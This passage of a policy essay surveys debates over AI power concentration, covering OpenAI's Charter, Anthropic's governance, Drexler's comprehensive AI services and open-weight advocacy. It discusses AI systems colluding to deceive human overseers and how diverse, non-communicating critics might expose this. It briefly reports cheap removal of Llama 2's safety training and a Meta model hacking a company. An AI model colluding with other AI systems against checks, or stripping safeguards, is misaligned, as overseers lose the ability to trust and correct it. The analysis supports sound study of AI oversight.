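OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, between Musk's departure and the creation of the for-profit arm. The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and gave OpenAI the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others build it.

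**Broadly distributed benefits.** OpenAI promised to use any influence it obtained over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". This limits how OpenAI may use its power but doesn't cap how much it may have. "Unduly" implies that some concentration is acceptable, and OpenAI didn't say how much. It also declared that its primary fiduciary duty (the duty to put someone else's interests first) was to humanity. Humanity cannot vote or sue, so in practice it was up to the board and the state attorneys general who supervise charities to enforce that duty.

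OpenAI feared that late AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

Suppose OpenAI thinks a rival has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, while its own project is four years away. If it judges that the rival is careful and shares its values, then under its promise it should stop competing and help. At 40%, the typical trigger would not apply. If both projects have a 60% chance, it is unclear whether the promise applies, because it concerns a project that gets close before OpenAI does.

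OpenAI did not name anyone outside the company to make these judgements. It would have to estimate a competitor's chances without seeing most of its research, and anyone who wanted to keep racing could say that the competitor did not share OpenAI's values. A merger could also hurt investors, but in a draft announcement of the for-profit arm in 2019, OpenAI said it would merge with a value-aligned organisation even if they received nothing.

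The promise allows for a single leading project, provided it is careful. If every lab made the same promise and kept it, all of them would end up working for whichever was ahead. This would be a unipolar outcome among companies, without the mutual checks Brockman had described in 2016. He had made a related argument in January 2018, when he wrote to Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". Hanson's share-swapping idea had a similar purpose but would have left the rivals in place.

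**Technical leadership.** OpenAI said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. This is in tension with the previous clause, because a lab that must stay in front to have influence has to take part in the race it fears until someone else is about to win.

As part of its "cooperative orientation," OpenAI promised to work with other institutions and to provide public goods, which at the time included publishing most of its research. It said it expected to publish less later because of safety and security concerns, which made public a position Sutskever had taken privately in 2016.

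### Anthropic's answer

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who had both worked on GPT-2 and its release, founded Anthropic in 2021 with five other former OpenAI colleagues. OpenAI had begun as a counterweight to Google, and Anthropic was now a third contender. Murgia (2026) argues in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* that the split produced a race towards ever more powerful models. The split also meant that no one person's departure or takeover could decide the direction of the whole field, which is an advantage to anyone who fears a single holder of AGI.

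Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. In 2023 it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company and hold a special class of stock, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. At first this stock let them elect one of five directors, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains. The number would rise to two and then three, a majority, as time passed or the company raised more money. Large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

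The trust deals with the problem that Sutskever and Brockman raised in 2017, because no founder or investor can choose most of the board, but it does not give the public a say.

### Which commitments stand in late 2026

OpenAI's non-profit still formally controls the company. Under a restructuring that the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed in October 2025, the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became a public benefit corporation. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the restructuring. Those nine have to decide when the mission should override the interests of a company they also direct. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, is one of the two directors who are not on the company's board.

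In November 2023 an earlier OpenAI board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. Musk had been right about the power of being able to leave, although here the employees' threat protected a chief executive from the board that was supposed to be able to remove him.

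OpenAI's restructuring replaced the cap on investors' returns with ordinary shares. The early promise about even distribution is also gone. In its 2024 tax filing, OpenAI cut its mission statement to a single sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity, with no mention of safety (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*).

The Charter, with its promise to stop and assist, was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, but the five principles that OpenAI (2026) names as its guide do not include that promise. When Altman set out those principles in April, he wrote only that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. This was a forecast; he named no trigger and did not offer to give up the lead. He also promised to be open about changes to the company's principles, but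 did not explain why the earlier promise was missing.

OpenAI has never announced that the trigger has been met. With three American labs close together at the frontier, it would be hard to say which of them the others should assist. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company had been working with the other two on safety for several weeks. All three continued to compete. By November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* was describing competition as something that helps prevent concentrated power. OpenAI still states a commitment against concentrating power, though in different words, but its willingness to yield to a single careful leader has largely disappeared.

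Anthropic's trust has kept its board majority since the company listed on the stock market in November 2026. It elects four of the seven directors, though one of those choices needs additional approval (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The trustees choose their own successors. They have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so their influence depends mainly on whom they put on the board.

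The listing also gave the seven founders new power. A company they own together holds one special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which is enough to elect the other three directors. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes two limits. If most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders, and the share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. No single founder has the control that Musk wanted in 2017, but the founders and trustees together choose every director.

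Outside investors have much less say. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google owns 13.4%, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. Google, which Altman and Musk set out to beat in 2015, also owns another of the three leading American labs outright.

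## Distributed AI services and shared abundance, from 2018

Bostrom and Yudkowsky usually imagined superintelligence as a single system with goals of its own. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thought AI could become just as capable without taking that form. He worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and began circulating documents on the subject there in late 2016. They became a book-length report, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019).

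Drexler's position rests on two arguments. The technical one is that many limited systems could together do everything people want from an AGI. The economic one, which he presented at a London conference in 2018, is that AI could make the world so much richer that rivals would gain more by sharing than by fighting.

### From automated research to general services

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client using limited time and resources. Translation is one of his main examples. An excellent translator needs to know about history, chemistry and human motives, but it only turns one text into another. Developers can also freeze it after training, so it keeps translating without learning anything new.

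No single service of this kind is general. The generality comes from research and development:

1. If AI keeps advancing, it will eventually be able to do any task that people do.
2. AI research consists of such tasks, including designing training algorithms, building benchmarks and testing products. None of them requires competence at everything.
3. Developers can therefore automate AI research piece by piece, and each piece speeds up the rest. This is recursive self-improvement in the sense used here, but it happens across many tools and teams. No machine has to rewrite itself.
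4. Once automated research can supply a new service for whatever a client wants, the services as a whole amount to general intelligence.

Drexler called the end point comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. His slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, explain that "comprehensive" in CAIS plays the same role as "general" in AGI. Like Hanson, he expected progress to come from many contributors, but he thought it could become explosively fast.

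In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence in every domain, contrary to what Drexler and many of his opponents assume. If Reed is right, automated research alone would lead neither to comprehensive services nor to a superintelligent agent.

Cancer research shows how the services might fit together. Soares, writing for MIRI, had imagined people telling a superintelligence to cure cancer, a goal that would not stop it from stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on. Drexler replied that cancer research involves many tasks, and that it would not be sensible to develop a single system to do them all.

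Suppose the aim is a new cancer drug. Several AI systems model the disease and propose competing compounds. Others look for flaws in each proposal and predict how it would affect patients. Separate systems plan the experiments, analyse the results and help a funding body compare projects. Regulators, doctors and patients still decide what goes ahead, as the law often requires, and AI can flag the proposals most likely to worry them. Each system completes its own task within a budget, and none is assigned the open-ended goal of eliminating cancer by any means.

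This arrangement would fail if the systems conspired to deceive people. Drexler proposes making conspiracy difficult by using many systems with different training and information, assigning some to find fault, and letting none remember earlier cases. A single honest critic could then expose a deception, but the safeguard weakens as the systems become more alike. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky encouraged Drexler to write up a version of this idea around 1990, but he put it off for more than 25 years.

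Drexler also expected people to keep making the largest decisions themselves. In long-term strategy, quality matters more than speed, and a system that can make an excellent decision can also offer a person several excellent options. In missile defence and financial trading, where speed is an advantage, competition will push people to let AI act directly.

### Many systems, perhaps one owner

Drexler expected AI research to remain spread across many groups, so that no single system would be more capable than all other AI. Developers could also run many copies of any successful design in different roles and use some copies to check others. This outcome is multipolar if one counts AI systems.

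A world of many AI services could still be dominated by one company or state. In the cancer example, one company could own every service. Drexler wrote that research automation is compatible with either strong or weak centralisation. If progress accelerates and depends on private tools, the leader could pull far ahead, and he accepted that this could give it a decisive strategic advantage. He saw possible uses for both arrangements, since centralisation makes control easier, while dividing complementary capabilities between organisations would make them depend on one another.

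Drexler has not said much about which is more likely. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the future of economic concentration among the questions he leaves underexplored. That is a large gap for people whose main fear is a small group with too much power.

His objection to a single ruling AI is much clearer. He argued that nobody could define human values in a way most people would accept, or build a system they would trust to run the world. He also argued that an attempt to take control would provoke powerful opponents to strike first.

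### The case for unified agents

The AI researcher Richard Ngo spent several months discussing the model with Drexler and remained sceptical. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) agreed that services might replace people in most demanding jobs well before anyone built a superhuman AGI. But he argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

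Ngo could not see, for example, how separate services would divide the work of writing his own essay, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. Systems that learned a whole task from start to finish were already outperforming systems that people had divided into parts. If many services need the same abilities, building those abilities once takes less work than building them separately for each service.

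Drexler's report partly answered this. He argued that training a system on a whole task works well within that task, but that broad ability benefits from components that have learned elsewhere. For example, a system trained only on road data may rarely encounter a child running after a ball, but a component that models human behaviour more widely would have learned about this from playgrounds.

Events soon supported Ngo's view of how developers would build capable AI. OpenAI published GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years later, criticises the report for neglecting foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The report had given the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task.

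Drexler reviewed his predictions at about the same time, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. He admitted that language models made general agents easier to build than he had thought, and he now considered it likely that someone would build them. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unified agent would be more valuable than a well-organised group of task-focused agents. He pointed out that a general model can play a narrow role, and that developers were already adapting models to particular jobs.

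People might also turn a collection of services into an agent. In Ngo's example, one AI recommends a company's strategy, another carries it out, and the chief executive can no longer improve on either. The company then has little reason to keep the executive, and may combine the services into one system with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats. The 2019 report concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

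Drexler replies that dangerous agents would arrive after superintelligent services were already available for defence. People could use those services to simulate attacks, design protections and put them in place beforehand. This requires a period in which defenders have the services and nobody has yet assembled them into a hostile agent. Drexler gives reasons to think that services will come first, but not that this period will be long enough to prepare.

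### Agent teams in 2026

In 2026 developers commonly run AI agents in teams, with some planning the work and others carrying it out or checking it. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a look back on two years of essays, Drexler presents the move towards such systems as support for his view. He argues that "agentic" workflows mostly organise work on tasks and do not depend on an AI pursuing goals of its own.

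The division of labour does look like the one Drexler described, but the systems doing the work are often copies of one general-purpose model with different instructions, not the separately developed specialists he imagined in the 2019 report. He has adjusted to this. The summary of his June 2025 essay on orchestration, in the *AI Prospects* archive, describes even being a generalist as "a specialized role".

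That answer does less for safety. Copies of one model share their training, and many teams let them exchange messages and remember earlier work. The 2019 report lists similarity between systems and repeated interactions among the conditions that help them collude. Getting independent critics would require training them differently or buying them from different developers, and keeping some of them from communicating. Drexler's safeguards are therefore available in 2026, but a team does not get them just by having many members.

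Agent teams also show that the number of AI systems is a poor measure of how widely control is spread. If a thousand agents run on one company's model, that company can alter all of them or cut off access. Altman has spoken against a single superintelligence, but a world of many AI systems from one supplier would meet that objection without spreading power.

### The Paretotopian argument

Drexler's economic argument is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler used "Paretotopia" for a range of futures in which every party gains enormously.

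Drexler began with two parties that divide a fixed stock of resources, with half a unit each. If the total grows by 50% and one party takes 90% of it, the other falls from 0.5 units to 0.15. If the total grows a thousandfold and one party again takes 90%, the other has 100 units, 200 times what it started with. Drexler thought AI could bring growth on this scale within the period decision-makers plan for.

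He measured the value of resources with a logarithm, so that every doubling is worth the same amount to whoever gets it. Using natural logarithms, raising a share from 50% to 90% adds

ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.59 units of utility,

while thousandfold growth adds

ln(1,000) ≈ 6.91.

The growth is worth nearly twelve times as much as the larger share. Drexler made his case with diagrams and did not calculate how much risk would deter a greedy party, but the figure follows from his assumptions. Suppose one party is certain to seize 90%, and the conflict has a probability p of destroying the growth while leaving existing resources intact. Seizure beats an equal split only if

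0.59 > 6.91 × p,

which means that p must be below about 8.5%. The threshold is much higher when there is less growth to lose.

| Growth in total resources | Utility from growth | Risk of losing the growth at which a sure seizure stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | None: seizure always pays |
| 10 times | 2.30 | 25.5% |
| 1,000 times | 6.91 | 8.5% |

If growth is only 50%, seizure is worthwhile even if it is certain to destroy that growth, because 90% of the old total is more than half of the new one. A war that also destroyed existing wealth would make seizure less attractive in every row.

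The argument depends on conflict putting growth at risk. Suppose instead that the parties can fight without slowing the expansion, and that the winner gets 90% and the loser 10%. With a probability q of winning, fighting is better than an equal split if

q × ln(0.9) + (1 − q) × ln(0.1) > ln(0.5).

This holds when q is above about 73%. Thousandfold growth adds 6.91 to every possible outcome, so the threshold stays the same and abundance does not discourage the gamble in this case. The bloodless disarmament that Forethought speculated about would be an example, if the attacker could be confident of success.

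Drexler acknowledges part of the problem in a footnote to a 2024 essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. A plain logarithm gives the same value to doubling an income of $100,000 as to doubling one of $100 million. He thinks most people living on $100,000 today would care far more about the first doubling. If he is right, gaining or losing part of one's share would matter less after vast growth, and even small losses from fighting might deter it. This is plausible for personal consumption but less convincing for governments, which also want resources to protect themselves and influence others.

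### Why rivals might fight anyway

Some goals do not get easier to share as the world grows richer, since two states cannot both be first even if each becomes a thousand times wealthier. Drexler suggested that everyone could keep their relative position at a far higher standard of living, with billionaires building starships while the poorest people had only orbital spacecraft. That might satisfy people who want to keep their rank, but not those who want to overtake someone, and Drexler accepts that the desire for power over others remains a problem.

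Security is a harder problem, because a tenth of an enormous economy may be worth less than half of a small one if the owner of the other nine tenths can build an army that nobody can resist. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler writes that abundance "doesn't address security". He proposes that rivals use AI to produce defensive systems quickly and on a very large scale, until attacking no longer makes sense. To show that these systems are defensive, the rivals would use what he calls structured transparency. For instance, inspectors might receive automatically redacted data, or put only certain questions to a database, and only with the permission of several parties.

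The 2019 report described a more demanding version, with continuing surveillance of anyone who might be a threat and security services with overwhelming resources. Drexler wanted those services to be impartial, but he did not say who would run them. A body that could block every attack in the world might be close to a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even with thousands of independent AI systems under it.

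Rivals have another reason to fight if the division of gains is permanent. Drexler's model treats that division as a single large decision, because a series of small ones would bring back the ordinary struggle over shares, but a single decision may also be final. A state that expects its share to be fixed for centuries has more reason to resist a poor offer than one that hopes to catch up later, and it may prefer to act before its rival becomes too strong.

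Drexler's essays since 2024 deal partly with where AI technology is heading and partly with how governments might change course despite these fears. *AI Prospects* grants that competition limits what governments can do in the near term. In May 2025 Drexler argued against betting the future on winning an AI arms race. He later summarised the point in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*: no state can be sure what its rivals have developed in secret, how good its own intelligence is, or how a conflict between AI systems would end. This uncertainty should make a planned seizure less attractive, but it can also push a government to race harder for fear that a rival is already ahead.

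Drexler doesn't expect leaders to adopt his proposals soon. He wants analysts and advisers to work out verification schemes and draft agreements now, so that governments have something to turn to when events discredit their present policies. He thinks a military build-up could also help, if one side used it to press the other into recognising a shared interest in cooperation. The other side would have to believe this was the purpose, but a build-up for coercive diplomacy looks much like preparation for war.

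## Open-weight advocates and the case for wide access, from 2022

A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer cut off its users, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running the model. Open-weight advocates gained a wide following in August 2022, when the start-up Stability AI published its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Meta followed in February 2023 with Llama, a language model that it offered only to approved researchers. Someone leaked the weights within about a week, and in July Meta released Llama 2 to the public. Advocates often call such models "open source", but most developers keep their training data private and some restrict who may use the model. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users, for instance, needed Meta's permission to use Llama 2.

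### Why advocates fear concentration most

In March 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the concentration of power through proprietary AI was a much bigger danger than anything else. He expects AI assistants to supply most of the information people see, and thinks people will need a variety of them for the same reason they need a free press. He also thinks a few American companies cannot serve every language and culture. With open weights, developers in India can adapt a model to the country's 22 official languages without depending on the model's maker.

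LeCun's ranking of the dangers depends on a technical forecast. He doubts that language models will lead to human-level AI, and he expects engineers to make more capable systems controllable as they build them. Someone who thinks a model could soon escape control has to weigh that danger, which publishing the weights would increase, against the danger of monopoly.

In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), the technologist and science-fiction author Ramez Naam calls concentrated power the greatest risk. He uses "plural AI" to mean AI capabilities that are widely spread. A few months earlier, his *Two AI Futures to Choose From* had contrasted plural AI with a single superintelligence built by whoever got there first. Naam argues that concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, while the fear of runaway AI rests on thought experiments. He therefore puts the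 burden of proof on people who want to restrict access.

Naam has much more historical evidence on his side, but it comes only from technologies that people have already built, so the lack of a precedent for runaway AI is weak evidence that it could not happen. One reader of his essay compared a world with many AIs to one with a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. How well that comparison fits depends on whether AI helps defenders as much as it helps attackers.

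Naam also thinks a world with many AI powers is achievable, because AI models lack the features that made operating systems a natural monopoly. People stay with an operating system because their software runs on it and their colleagues use it, but they can easily switch from one AI model to another. This is a good reason to doubt that one company will win the market by locking in its customers. It doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI becomes dominant by improving itself, because that doesn't depend on having customers.

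Advocates also argue that restrictions would protect the leading AI companies. In October 2023 LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would leave a small number of companies in control of AI. A company with billions in revenue can afford to apply for a licence and argue with a regulator, but a university group often cannot.

Meta, LeCun's employer, had its own interest in this argument. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reported that doubters thought Meta embraced openness because it had come late to AI and wanted to break open the field. That is a reason to be wary of Meta's promises, but advocates with no model to sell make the same argument about incumbents.

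### Resilience against nonproliferation

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are two of those advocates. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they describe AI as a powerful tool that will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They reject fast takeoff and do not find the usual idea of superintelligence coherent.

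They contrast two policies. Nonproliferation means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI, through measures such as chip export controls, licences and bans on open weights. Resilience means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. For biological weapons, this would include screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would also help against terrorists who don't use AI.

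Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation would be very hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also think it would create single points of failure. If thousands of applications depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If a government has relied on keeping a model secret, it will have few other defences when the weights leak.

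Kapoor and Narayanan developed the argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that nuclear nonproliferation could work, at great cost, because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent, and adversaries can match the best models within months. To stop capable AI from spreading, a government would have to restrict open weights, then paid access to capable models, and perhaps the movement of researchers. If restrictions delay adversaries by only a few months, Kapoor and Narayanan want defenders to spend that time preparing.

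This part of their case doesn't depend on AI being a normal technology. Someone who fears superintelligence could agree that national restrictions don't fully stop AI from spreading, but conclude, as MIRI does, that the world needs a much stricter international ban.

### Whether wide access helps defenders

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (2024), combined several of these arguments in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an open letter about Llama. He wrote that openness would keep power from concentrating in a few companies and spread the technology "more evenly and safely across society". He expected larger institutions to keep smaller bad actors in check, as long as everyone had models of about the same generation.

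Zuckerberg's safety case for open weights assumes that computing power will remain quite unevenly distributed. If a criminal and a government download the same model, the criminal can run one copy on a rented machine, while the government, with more computing power, can run thousands and look for weaknesses before the criminal finds them. Brockman's 2016 argument for OpenAI instead assumed roughly equal capabilities.

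Kapoor and Narayanan offer a precedent from computer security. Automated tools that anyone can download have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Defenders gained more than attackers, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers can act at once while organisations are slow to adopt new defences. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

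Advocates also argue that open models are better for research, because outsiders can take them apart, retrain them and repeat one another's experiments. A closed lab decides who may study its model and how. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if only a few companies can build advanced models, only their employees will have the deep access that safety research needs.

Outsiders can have access to a model's weights and still not understand them. Without the training data, they may be unable to tell where a behaviour came from. Nobody can see what someone does with a downloaded copy, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the owner of a closed model can more easily monitor how people use it.

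### Releases that nobody can take back

The best-known objection is that publication is irreversible. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, points out that nobody can contain a model after its release, and that users can retrain it to get around its safeguards. If a closed lab discovers that its model gives useful help with a biological weapon, it can quickly change the model. The developer of an open model can publish a safer version, but anyone who wants the old one can keep it.

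A licence gives a developer little control over how others use an open-weight model. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an early Llama model, although Meta's terms banned military uses. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not switch the model off.

Removing safeguards can also be cheap. In 2023 a team that included Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research undid the safety training of a Llama 2 chat model for less than $200, with little loss of general ability. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights therefore needs to know what the model can do after a user has retrained it, and good behaviour in the released version is only weak evidence of that.

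Zuckerberg replied in 2024 that secrecy would not work, because foreign spies could steal a model small enough to fit on a thumb drive. This weakens the case for relying on secrecy against China. It does less to justify publication, since a theft might give a model to one government, while publication makes it available to every government and criminal.

Many advocates prefer to judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to what attackers could already do with the internet and existing models. This test is sensible for a single release but can mislead over a series. If ten successive releases each raise an attacker's chance of success by 5% compared with the one before, each increase looks small, but together they raise it by about 63%. A government or company that uses this test also needs a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do in 2022.

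### The computing power that openness leaves out

Publishing weights does not give anyone the data centres needed to train the next model, and even running a large model takes expensive equipment. In October 2026 Meta published a model with 816 billion parameters (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 816 gigabytes. Meta promotes the model for home use, but running it at home takes two top-end Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each.

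Advocates can reasonably reply that several competing companies host the model, so an ordinary user who falls out with one can move to another. Meta also publishes a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, that can run on a personal computer. A small country could use either model to run public services without permission from an American lab.

The small country would still not be an equal power. If AI systems do much of the world's research and fighting, a state that can run a million copies will have a large advantage over one that can run a hundred, even if every copy is identical. The small country also depends on others to publish new models. It can keep the old weights for ever, but they will become less useful each year if the leading developers stop releasing new ones. Open weights make it harder to cut people off from existing AI, but a small number of companies and governments still control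 the development of future AI.

### Ball's claim about investment

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, claimed in July 2026 that open weights slow investment at the frontier. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion on a model and earns $1.5 billion a month above its running costs until someone releases an equally good open model. Competing hosts then drive the price down to roughly the cost of running the model, and the lab's margin disappears. If the open model arrives after 12 months, the lab has earned $18 billion and can pay for another training run, but if it arrives after four, the lab has earned only $6 billion, $4 billion less than it spent.

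In practice some margin would remain, because some customers will pay for a model that is a few months ahead and others want a supplier who takes responsibility when something fails. Investors were willing to buy shares in Anthropic in November 2026 although strong open models were only months behind. This doesn't refute Ball, because they might have invested more without that competition.

A company that earns its money in other ways can also keep paying for open models. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that selling access to AI was not Meta's business, so publishing Llama would not undercut its revenue. An American ban on open weights would do little to restore the labs' margins while Chinese companies continued to publish their models' weights.

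People also disagree about whether slower investment would be bad. It would worry anyone who wants the American labs to stay ahead of China. Someone who fears a reckless race might welcome it, as long as the open releases did not create a worse danger. Naam, who wants to erode monopoly power, may accept lower profits for a dominant lab.

### Meta's retreat and partial return

Meta was the Western company most closely identified with open weights, but Zuckerberg had never promised to publish everything. In April 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would hold back a model if a qualitative change in its abilities made release irresponsible. In July 2025, shortly after setting up Meta Superintelligence Labs, he wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign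 that Meta might scale back its open releases. That November, LeCun announced he was leaving to start his own company. Meta launched its next family of models, Muse Spark, in 2026 and kept the weights private.

Zuckerberg cited safety, but Meta had other reasons. Llama 4 had disappointed many developers in April 2025, and the company was spending heavily to catch up with its rivals. The public record does not show how much each reason mattered.

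Zuckerberg changed direction again on 10 August 2026. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he called a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. Griffin and Wagner (2026), in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, read this as a challenge to OpenAI and Anthropic. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, noted that the essay appeared days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company.

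Meta released Muse Glimmer the same day under a permissive licence, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). It also promised to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2. By the time that larger model came out in October, Meta had already launched Muse Spark 1.3. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that the company would not say whether it would also release 1.3's weights. She added that the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but that the exemption does not cover frontier models.

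Meta therefore now publishes some models and decides case by case about the rest. Muse Spark Open comes with extra safety training and a licence that limits commercial use. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether each release met them. But Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes and could probably undo this arrangement, so relying on Meta to prevent concentrated power means relying largely on him.

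### DeepSeek and the Chinese lead in open models

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. It performed close to OpenAI's best public model at the time, and its licence allowed almost any use. A week later Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Within days Altman wrote that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. That August OpenAI published its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

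R1 made it harder to argue that American companies could keep a capability scarce by keeping their own models closed. Chinese models have since become more popular abroad because their prices are low and their capabilities are improving, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Open weights suit companies short of chips, because foreign users can run the models on their own hardware.

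In October 2026, Meta advertised Muse Spark Open as the most capable open-weight model from the United States, a sign of how far the lead had moved. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) presented it as an answer to Chinese models, whereas Zuckerberg had once presented Llama mainly as a check on closed American labs.

Advocates now depend heavily on Chinese companies, and therefore on what Beijing allows. In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. On 16 October the government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reported that the draft would ban the export of core technology from large models trained on key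 sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve national defence or core government work. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reported that officials called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any particular country.

The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and other online services. AsiaOne described a simplified licensing process for future open-source exports. That rule is mild, but the government could still refuse a licence. The exemption protects access to models people already have, which Beijing could not have taken back anyway, and does not guarantee access to future ones.

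### What advocates want for the most capable models

LeCun is the least willing to accept limits. He has argued that governments should regulate particular uses of AI but not research and development.

Zuckerberg would give the American government early access to the most powerful models, along with engineers to find and patch security flaws. According to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence*, he presents this as a way to protect infrastructure without delaying public access. But early access means the government gets a model before the public does, so the public would have to wait at least as long as the patching takes.

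Naam considers competition among several closed labs much safer than a single lab. He sees open weights as a further protection but does not insist that every frontier model be open. He also wants developers to use their AIs to check one another's. He says he would reconsider if he came to believe that a model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. People who already believe this disagree with him about the facts but may share his fear of concentrated power.

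Narayanan and Kapoor concede that open releases could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They want policymakers to promote such releases cautiously for now and be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. Changing course would affect only later models, though, because those already published would remain in circulation.

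## Accelerationists and their division over national dominance, from 2022

Accelerationists, who want faster progress and fewer restraints, formed a movement on Twitter in 2022 called effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The name plays on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that includes many people worried about AI. Its supporters call e/acc leaderless, but its best-known figure posted as Beff Jezos. In December 2023, Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. He had about 67,000 followers at the time, according to the newsletter Studio Dirt.

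### Growth as the will of the universe

Verdon and a second pseudonymous writer set out the theory in July 2022, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022). Their argument runs from physics to politics:

1. Matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more energy and turns it into entropy, which is roughly energy too dispersed to use. They take this idea, called dissipative adaptation, from the physicist Jeremy England.
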